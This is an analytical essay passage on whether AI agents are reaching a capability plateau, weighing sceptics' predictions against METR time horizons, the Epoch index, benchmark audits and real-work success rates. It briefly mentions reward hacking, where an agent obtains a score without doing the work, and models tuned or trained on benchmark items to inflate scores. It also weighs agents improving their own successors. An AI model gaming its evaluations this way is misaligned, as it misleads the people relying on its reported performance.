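LeCun made the prediction about the table on Lex Fridman's podcast. He said that no text explains something so obvious, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, ChatGPT, which at first ran on a text-only model, could answer such questions. The failed prediction weakens one of his premises, because text evidently conveys more about the physical world than he thought. It is weaker evidence about whether a language model could control a robot's hand.

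Ruthenis's claim about successive GPT models can be compared with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra* list scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. The score rose by about 10 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and by nearly 16 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. But Ruthenis was writing about gains from much larger pretraining runs, and newer models also rely heavily on reinforcement learning. He had also said in advance that jumps on benchmarks would be meaningless. The index contradicts the slowdown he expected but doesn't show whether pretraining alone has diminishing returns.

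FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that the best score on its hardest tier was about 5% in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. Ruthenis had thought that AI might quickly master this particular test, so the result alone doesn't refute him. But he also wrote that if mathematics as a whole were "solved", the rest of his predictions might no longer hold. A high score on one benchmark is well short of that, but it brings that outcome closer than he expected.

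Later evidence counts more strongly against Ruthenis's doubts about long tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled humans. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model when Ruthenis wrote. By May 2026, METR had measured at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Ruthenis had already objected that METR's tasks are cleaner than real work, and that objection still applies to the new measurements.

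The failed predictions mostly named a task or a date. Those that have not failed tend to be broader, with later deadlines or none. There has been less chance to prove them wrong, so their survival is weaker evidence than the others' failure. However, a model can pass every narrow test that a sceptic proposes and still lack an ability that none of those tests measured.

### Could competent engineers find what they lack?

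In the comments on Herd's post, Vladimir Nesov suggested that language-model agents might improve themselves even if the sceptics are right that they can't come up with important new ideas. Agents that use tools well and rarely make serious mistakes could be good enough engineers to keep improving their successors with established methods. They could build more training environments, fix faults in the training software and run the next round of training. Each round would produce somewhat better agents, and one of them might eventually be able to come up with important new ideas without a human having to supply that ability.

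This argument assumes that established methods can eventually produce the missing ability. If each gain is smaller than the last, progress may level off before then. If the first gain is g and each later gain is a fraction r of the one before, the total approaches g / (1 − r). Suppose the first gain is 10 points and the ability requires 25. The total would approach only 20 if r is 0.5, but 50 if r is 0.8. Nobody knows the real values, or whether originality can be reached through such gains at all. It may require the kind of new idea that the agents cannot produce.

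Testing can partly replace originality and judgement. Suppose that one in 1,000 proposed changes is a real advance, and an agent can't identify it without testing. Finding an advance would cost about $1,000 on average if each test cost $1, but $1 billion if each test were a $1 million training run. Poor judgement is therefore a minor handicap when tests are quick and cheap, but a serious one in the search for a new architecture, where small experiments may not predict results at full size.

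Nesov himself also pointed out that agents' missing abilities might cancel out their speed advantage over people. Human-led research would then still be faster, limited mainly by the supply of computing power. People might find the next design before the agents' cycle produced it, even if that cycle could work in principle.

Herd argued that developers will inevitably make progress towards general problem-solving because it is so valuable, and that the world is therefore unlikely to be left for long with agents that can only use tools. The argument is plausible as a forecast of what companies will attempt, but it gives no reason to think they will succeed with language models.

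AI may automate some of the search for a different design. Kahn notes that Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover reinforcement-learning algorithms, and takes his hiring as a sign that the company will automate some of its research. If that work succeeded, Silver could be right about which design wins, and AI would have helped find it.

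### When is a design new?

The agents of 2026 differ a great deal from the text predictors of 2022. Developers train them on the results of their actions, many of them can process images, and their harnesses give them tools and notes. But their training still begins with pretraining on a huge body of human text. Removing that stage would be a clear break, and Ineffable plans to do so. An AI that reached the level of current agents without pretraining or imitation would be a new design by almost anyone's standard.

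AlphaProof does not pass this test because DeepMind started it from a Gemini language model, as Caleb Biddulph pointed out in the discussion of Herd's post. Silver and Sutton's best example of learning from experience therefore also shows what a language model can become.

Hybrids will be harder to classify. A future agent might use a language model to understand requests, a JEPA model to plan movements and a continually learning network to remember its work. Researchers could classify it by disabling the parts one at a time. If they removed the language model and the agent lost only its ability to chat, but could still plan and learn, the language model would be an interface to a new design. If the agent lost most of its knowledge and planning ability, the other parts would be extensions of the old design.

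Some of the apparent disagreement about the future also comes from differing definitions. Herd put the chance that language-model agents would lead to AGI at around 60%, but he included any system whose models learned substantially from human language, whatever else it contained. Ruthenis thought the "different approach" might be only a slight tweak to the language-model architecture. A pretrained language model with one modification that let it learn continually could prove both right, so before betting against each other they would have to agree on whether that modification counts as a different approach.

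## Do agent benchmarks show a plateau?

No major measure of agent capability showed a plateau by late 2026, but several no longer had enough hard tasks to detect one. The most cited measure, METR's time horizon, measures how difficult a task an agent can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person needs to do it. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work on its own.

### How METR measures a time horizon

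METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and security and times them on each task. They get the same instructions and tools as the agents and are asked to finish as fast as they can. A task typically gets about four human attempts (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so successes of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, it had no valid timing and used an expert's estimate instead. One task in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the method, is to speed up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

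Agents then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, each with a limit on tokens and time. An automatic scorer marks every run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which the agent gets the score without doing the work. The agent's speed within those limits does not affect the result.

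Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β log₂ t

P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. At 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. At 80% the left side is log 4, or about 1.39, which gives 2^((α − 1.39)/β). With β at 0.6 and a 50% horizon of two hours, the 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

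A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. Using its original task suite, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

The tasks are also much tidier than most work. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that METR rated their messiness at 3.2 out of 16 on average, while writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. On real tasks inside AI companies, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, although OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports rising success on such tasks too.

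### From four minutes to more than 16 hours

The table gives METR's 50% horizons in round numbers, mostly from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The last entry is the last point METR added to this version of its chart, in May 2026.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
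| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. That is about seven and a half doublings in just under three years, or one every four to five months.

METR's trend lines give different growth rates depending on the starting date. The time horizon doubles about every seven months for models since 2019. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* update, METR (2026) found doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, these three rates would take it to roughly 40, 80 or 200 hours a year later. All three lines show steady improvement.

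*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes the faster rate to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning. Developers could cheaply multiply the computing power for this stage of training while it was a small part of the total, but not once it became a large part. The post therefore predicts that the seven-month rate will return by 2027. This forecast is reasonable, but a horizon that doubles every seven months is far from a plateau.

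Errors in the human timings affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. A blogger who writes as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with those errors included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR's timings were all too long by the same proportion, every horizon would fall together and the doubling time would stay the same. METR may also have given its harder tasks to its strongest engineers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are. That bias might change the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for it.

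Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. They fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to task length and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the progress between GPT-4 and o1 less impressive than it appeared, but it doesn't reduce the later gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

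### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the agent fails. Its suite has 228 tasks, and the January update raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Only five of those 31 have measured human times. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five tasks in the suite reach 16 hours.

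With so few long tasks, one unexpected success can move the estimate a great deal. METR's 95% confidence interval is 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview. Both intervals are consistent with a standstill at 20 hours, and also with a rise from 6 hours to 50. David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the task suite as nearly saturated. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the leading model's time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts had been much too conservative, although she did not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally.

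METR's new results, published in November, showed some capabilities still improving exponentially. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) covered abilities that matter for AI research and warned that these are getting harder to measure. METR's new task suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

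Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One round of poor results shows a weakness, but it would be evidence of a plateau only if several generations of models did equally badly. The exponential trend comes from tasks with checkable answers and may not hold for other tasks.

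### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids part of the problem by linking many tests together. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as

score = σ(a(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Epoch estimates all of these together. Suppose GPT-4 scores 20% on one test and o1 scores 90%, while on a harder test o1 scores 10% and GPT-5 scores 60%. The two tests place all three models on one scale, even if neither could compare GPT-4 with GPT-5 usefully on its own.

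According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress on this index was therefore close to steady for two years, at a rate far above the point or less a year that would amount to a plateau. (Anthropic's internal version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).)

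Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. A rise of 14 or 15 points a year therefore implies a doubling about every four months. This agrees with METR's recent trend, which is reassuring, but it isn't independent evidence because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

Unlike the values on METR's chart, the index's points have no meaning outside its own scale, so nobody can say what work an agent with a score of 170 could do. The index also depends on a supply of new benchmarks, since models could eventually saturate every test in it.

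### ARC-AGI, SWE-bench and OSWorld

A model can score near the maximum on an old test and much lower on a new one. In the first ARC-AGI benchmark, a model has to work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In the third, released in March 2026, an agent plays small interactive games without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. The older test had almost no room left to show progress, but on the newer one the best score at launch, four months earlier, had been about 0.5%.

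GPT-6 Astra then received two scores on ARC-AGI-3 on the same day in September. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. The weights were the same, so the harness accounts for the 37-point gap. Only the 62.7% is a fair comparison with other models, and plotting 99.9% after Opus 5's 30.16% would exaggerate the improvement in the model. But looking only at the standard score would underestimate what the whole agent could do. Whether the benchmark was almost saturated also depended on the harness.

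Defective tests can make benchmark scores level off even while agents improve, as SWE-bench Verified shows. Developers used this set of 500 software faults from real projects for years to compare coding agents. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*. An agent whose correct fixes differed from what the tests expected could fail all of these problems, which would limit its score to about 84%.

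The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores without any gain in skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and in September Epoch rated it "Flawed". Even when the tests worked, passing them was a weak standard. METR's *Notes* describe a study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed. Flat scores on SWE-bench Verified could therefore mean that agents had stopped improving, that they had solved every problem with a sound test, or that newer models had memorized fewer answers.

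OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer with a mouse and keyboard. *OSWorld* (Xie et al., 2024) reported that people completed about 72% of the benchmark's 369 tasks and the best model about 12%. Scores on OSWorld 2.0 can't be compared directly with scores on the first version. An agent that scores 80% on the first version and 40% on the second hasn't become worse, and the difference doesn't measure progress. To compare older agents with newer ones on OSWorld 2.0, evaluators would have to run the older agents on it too, which takes time and money and is sometimes impossible because a company has withdrawn the model.

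### Do small errors make long tasks impossible?

LeCun argued in 2023 that language models could not be reliable over long outputs. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. He thought only a major redesign could fix this.

The same formula applies to an agent's steps. If each step is correct with probability p, and one error ruins the task, the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of

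n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. At 99% accuracy n is about 69, and at 99.9% it is about 693. LeCun is right that success falls exponentially with length at any fixed accuracy. But cutting the error rate by a factor of ten makes the possible task about ten times longer, so the formula sets no permanent limit unless the error rate stops falling.

The argument also assumes that an agent can't recover from errors. In the repair of auth.ts, a wrong edit would have left a test failing, and the agent could have tried again. An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps but corrects nine out of ten of those errors has a fatal error rate of 0.1%, and could take about 693 steps before its chance of success fell to 50%. METR's series suggests that errors or failed recoveries became much rarer between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6. LeCun could reply that tests, tools and visible reasoning are the redesign he asked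 for, since he was criticizing a model that only produces one token after another. His original argument would then stand, but it would no longer apply to current agents.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that progress can look slower than it is because small gains in per-step accuracy compound over long tasks. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same overall success rate.

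Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then supplied words turn by turn and asked for a running total of the matching numbers. The models had all the facts and the method, so they only had to carry out the steps without a mistake. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were nearly perfect on a single turn.

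However, accuracy per step fell as the run went on, and models made more mistakes when the text already contained earlier ones. Larger models still had this problem, but models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided it. This supports part of LeCun's case, because errors can lead to more errors, but it also shows that a change in how models work can reduce the effect.

The experiment doesn't show that accuracy will keep rising. If accuracy p plateaued at 99.9%, the horizon would plateau at about 693 steps. Real projects also require an agent to choose the right plan, which the running-total task provided.

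### Does the failure rate stay constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate would then decay like a radioactive substance:

P(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 gives T₈₀ = T₅₀ × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32 × T₅₀. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours should therefore have an 80% horizon of about 3.2 hours.

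METR first measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 with its original task suite. The pair of figures for Opus 4.6 comes from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which used METR's estimate before a correction lowered it to 12 hours. For Mythos Preview, Naam gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours and the Forecasting Research Institute gives 3 hours 6 minutes.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
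|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | Any | 0.32 of the 50% horizon | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours | 1 hour | 0.07 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | 3 to 4 hours | At most 0.19 to 0.25 |

Every ratio is below Ord's prediction, most likely because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the agent's half-life is 16 hours on half the tasks and one hour on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. The ratio is 0.22, even though the failure rate is constant within every task. The average success rate soon falls below 80% because of failures on the hard tasks, but it stays above 50% for much longer because the agent still succeeds on most of the easy ones.

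METR's repeated runs support this explanation. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if runs were independent and only task length mattered, about 60% of model-task pairs would have all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Agents seem to fail mainly because a particular task is beyond them, and less often because of a random slip. So Ord's model is a useful approximation of how success falls with task length, but not a good description of why agents fail.

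Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* worried because the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon had fallen from 0.25 to 0.07, meaning the 80% horizon was growing more slowly. If agents were attempting longer tasks without becoming more dependable, that would bear on whether they are reaching a plateau. But METR fits a separate slope β to each model, and for recent models the slope depends on a few long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better on 11 of 12 measures. A single slope makes the ratio the same for every model, so the apparent decline disappears.

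The 80% horizon rose from about one hour for Opus 4.6 to three or four hours for Mythos Preview. This is better evidence against a plateau in early 2026 than the 50% figures, because METR still has many tasks in that range. Todd had expected a larger rise, to six hours, based on Anthropic's index.

### Why early data cannot rule out an S-curve

Many kinds of growth look exponential at first and then level off. The logistic curve is the standard example. If the horizon H has a ceiling K, then

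H(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))),

and its proportional growth rate at any moment is r(1 − H/K). At 1% of the ceiling, growth is 99% of its original rate. At 10% it is still 90%, so a doubling time that began at four months would have lengthened only to about four and a half. At half the ceiling it would be eight months, and at 90% it would be 40.

METR says it has seen no slowing, and that fitting a logistic curve to early data can give very different ceilings after small changes in the data. Suppose the true time horizon is 16 hours and the ceiling is either 160 hours or 1,600. The doubling times would differ by about 12 days. METR's estimates of the doubling time differ by 42 days depending on whether the trend starts in 2023 or 2024, so no one could tell the two ceilings apart.

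Waiting a year might not settle the question either. After about 13 months, the curve with the lower ceiling would reach 80 hours and the other about 133. METR's interval for Mythos Preview spans a factor of more than six, much wider than that gap. With a better suite, the difference could show up sooner, particularly if several consecutive models took longer than expected to double the horizon.

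The data are equally weak evidence against the opposite forecast, that growth will become faster than exponential. Todd reports that many people expect this because an agent that has learned to plan and correct itself over several weeks should be able to continue for several months. A reader of his essay objected that junior programmers who can build a feature in a few weeks still can't direct a years-long project. METR's measurements up to Mythos Preview can't settle that disagreement because the longest task in the Time Horizon 1.1 suite takes a person about 30 hours.

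## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Some gains carry over, but agents are much less reliable than benchmark trends imply when AI companies' own staff give them tasks. In autumn 2026 OpenAI and Google published success rates for such tasks, grouped by how long each would take a person. OpenAI's figures show its agents improving rapidly on tasks of several hours, though they still fail more than half of them.

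### Success on OpenAI's own tasks

OpenAI's first figures, from September, cover the use of coding agents across its research organization, including by people who manage projects or build infrastructure. Staff gave the agents their ordinary work rather than test problems written for the study, and an AI classifier judged afterwards whether each task had succeeded. METR times people on most of its tasks, but OpenAI grouped tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. If OpenAI's estimates are 50% too high, the "two-to-four-hour" tasks would take a person between 80 minutes and 2 hours 40 minutes.

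OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so its figures, though drawn from real work, probably overrepresent tasks that are easy to judge. A repaired script either runs or crashes, but it may take weeks to learn whether a suggested experiment was a good idea.

In the September figures, a task could count as successful even if a human helped. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. For its November update, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished tasks on their own.

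| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. If the tasks were comparable, the task length at which agents succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

But the tasks may not have been comparable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed, so staff may have learned which jobs to delegate. A changing mix could also understate the improvement, because people give harder work to a better model. Suppose an agent improves from 50% to 60% on easy tasks and from 20% to 30% on hard ones, while the share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 60%. Its overall success rate falls from 44% to 42%, even though it improved on both.

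Success rates also vary with the kind of work. Three of the rates below come from OpenAI's November summary. A Russian-language article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the rates for technical questions and for building environments.

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
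| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves finished models | 25% |

Task length may explain some of the spread, since answering a question usually takes less time than writing a serving system. But the low rate for building environments matters for self-improvement, because building them is one of the established methods Nesov's argument relies on. In autumn 2026, agents at OpenAI still needed people for most of that work.

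### Nine minutes at Google, 16 at OpenAI

Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covers only one period. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares Google and OpenAI at a success rate of 80%. Agents at Google reached that rate on tasks of about nine minutes. Naam puts OpenAI's figure at 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that agents use.

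He then compared these lengths with the 80% horizons derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index using the five-point rule of thumb. The real figures were 41 times shorter for Google and 33 times shorter for OpenAI, so the index implied about six hours for Google's agents and nearly nine for OpenAI's.

Argon's benchmark scores also look far better than nine minutes would suggest. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that it scored 77.9% on DeepSWE, a test of long software-engineering tasks. But in its safety report for the model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although agents were automating some components of it.

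### How much of the gap is real?

Part of the gap comes from whose working time the evaluators are estimating. METR's times come from generally skilled programmers who are new to the code. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. A task that METR would list at 160 minutes could then take an OpenAI engineer 16 minutes in a program the engineer wrote. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates assume such an expert, and the full factor of ten applies, the gaps shrink to about threefold and fourfold.

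The benchmark figures in the comparison are also partly extrapolated. METR's own 80% horizons reach only three to four hours. Naam's figures of six and nine hours come from extending the relation between Epoch's index and METR's results to newer models, and nobody knows whether the relation holds for those models.

Impossible requests reduce an agent's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. If 15% of requests were impossible for any agent, because the instructions contradict each other or a file is missing, and success on the rest followed METR's logistic curve with a slope β of 0.6, the measured 50% horizon would fall by about a third. The 80% horizon would fall by about four-fifths, because the agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% of requests were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Benchmark designers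 try to remove such tasks, but company staff send them to agents every day. Naam's adjustment for OpenAI is meant to account for this, but its size is uncertain.

The gap between the benchmark and real-work horizons could be tenfold or more, or it could be threefold or less. For forecasting, its size matters less than whether it is growing. A constant gap only means that real work lags behind the benchmarks. For example, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, real work would be 20 months behind. If the benchmark horizon doubled every four months but the real-work horizon doubled every eight, the gap would grow from 33-fold to 264-fold in two years.

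Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon (the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time) rose much more slowly from June to October than benchmark extrapolations predicted. This is compatible with the doubling of success on two-to-four-hour tasks since March. Drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two success rates for March, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The October rates give 2 hours 13 minutes and 16 minutes, respectively. On this calculation, the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third.

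The calculation is rough because it extends a line through two points to tasks much shorter than either. If the October rate for the longer tasks were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, more than twice the March figure. If a steady share of requests were impossible, that would also hold the 80% horizon down even as agents improved. So OpenAI's data are good evidence that agents became more capable on tasks of several hours, but weak evidence of how fast they became reliable on short ones.

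### Why automatic scoring flatters agents

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that software can score, because judging thousands of attempts by hand would take far too long. Naam points out that this selects for clear-cut tasks, even within computer science. "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" would make a good benchmark task, since the files contain the fault and the tests define success. A researcher is more likely to ask why this week's training run is learning more slowly than last week's. The cause might be a bug, a change in the data or chance, and some of the evidence might be in a colleague's messages. No test can confirm the answer, so the agent also has to decide when the evidence is good enough.

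Training adds to the advantage because reinforcement learning gives models a lot of practice on tasks scored like benchmarks. Developers may also tune a model to score well on popular tests, which people in the industry call "benchmaxxing". iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, a Czech article based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes Google employees who doubted that Argon's scores matched its practical ability. They complained that its programming was uneven, for example when it built websites and apps. A few employees' complaints cannot show how common the faults are, but the nine-minute figure suggests that their doubts had some basis.

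An automatic test can also pass work that a colleague would send back, like the SWE-bench repairs that project maintainers would have rejected. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that at OpenAI, too, work that seems finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

Some real work is as well specified as a benchmark, and agents can do it on a very large scale. Business Today reports that Argon agents are helping Google translate programs from C and C++ into Rust, including projects of more than 800,000 lines. The old program defines what the new one must do, and engineers can run both and compare the results. The benchmarks are probably a better guide to this kind of job than to a vague request, even one that would take a person only half an hour.

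### Do agents save programmers time?

An agent that often fails can still be useful if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a programmer three hours, and the agent's attempt takes half an hour to check and is worthless if it fails. At a 23% success rate, the programmer spends 2 hours 49 minutes on average, a saving of 6%. At 46%, the average is 2 hours 7 minutes, a saving of 29%. Below about 17%, the agent slows the programmer down, because checking takes more time than the successes save.

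METR found such a slowdown in early 2025. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes the trial, in which 16 experienced developers worked on major open-source projects they already knew well. They listed work they had planned, split it into tasks of an hour or two, and predicted how long each would take. METR then randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to be done with or without AI tools. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took. For the tasks that allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

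Tasks took 19% longer, relative to the developers' predictions, when the developers could use AI. Afterwards, they believed AI had made them 20% faster. They made their predictions before learning which tasks would allow AI, so general overoptimism about deadlines should cancel out. Inexperience with Cursor could more plausibly explain the slowdown, since only 44% had used it before, but the developers did not get faster as the trial went on. They also wrote 47% more lines of code with AI, relative to the predicted size of the task, so some of the extra time might have gone into more thorough work. METR considered this weak evidence.

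The slowdown is more consistent with METR's own benchmark than it may seem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of one hour, so it would have failed at least half of tasks this long even under benchmark conditions. The developers were also experts in their own code, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would.

The result no longer applies to current tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a follow-up study that newer models make developers materially faster, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work and did not want to risk having to do it by hand. The study therefore lost the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the gain in the raw data.

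Many developers also now run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If a programmer starts four two-hour jobs together and finishes them all after four hours, each job has taken twice as long as it would have alone, but the programmer has done eight hours of work in four.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the company's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. This is consistent with a success rate of 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, since an assistant that finishes almost half of such jobs unaided and helps with the rest is valuable. But it is a stated preference, and the developers METR studied were also sure that AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

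Counts of activity are also a poor measure of results. OpenAI found that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments in 2026, but cautioned that such numbers are hard to interpret and that its computing power had also grown. A researcher who runs twice as many experiments may not learn twice as much, because they may put less thought into choosing each one.

### Work outside programming

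A benchmark can leave out much of a job. *APEX-Agents* (2026), which tests agents on work done by financial analysts, management consultants and lawyers, drew on a survey of 227 of these professionals to design its tasks. They had 10.8 years of experience on average and spent 47% of their time on the core activities of their profession. The rest went to learning, administration, communication, meetings and unproductive time. An agent could therefore master every core activity and still not do the tasks that fill more than half of the working week. Some of those tasks might no longer be needed if an agent did the core work, but others, such as meetings with clients who are unhappy with a contract, would probably remain.

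People outside the AI companies mostly use AI as an assistant. LeadDev reports on a Google study of 15 million anonymized interactions with the Gemini app, Google's AI search mode and the Gemini API. An automatic classifier separated work from other uses and matched the work uses to a standard list of occupational tasks. The researchers found some significant use in many occupations, but little automation of whole tasks. This is weak evidence about what agents can do, since people who open a chat window usually want an answer, and many have never tried to delegate a job. But it suggests that higher benchmark scores have not yet changed how most people work with AI.

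### What the gap implies for a plateau

Agents can do far worse on real work than on benchmarks and still be improving at it. Going from nine-minute tasks to 18-minute tasks in a year is the same proportional improvement as going from six-hour tasks to 12-hour tasks. OpenAI's success rates on its own staff's work rose between March and October at both of the task lengths it highlighted, so they show no plateau there, unless nearly all of the rise came from better choices about what to delegate.

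The gap means a plateau in real work could go unnoticed. Models could keep improving on tasks with clear scores, because developers can train on similar ones, while making no progress on vague requests. The benchmark charts would look the same as they do now. The models' poor evaluation designs in METR's November results may be an early case of this.

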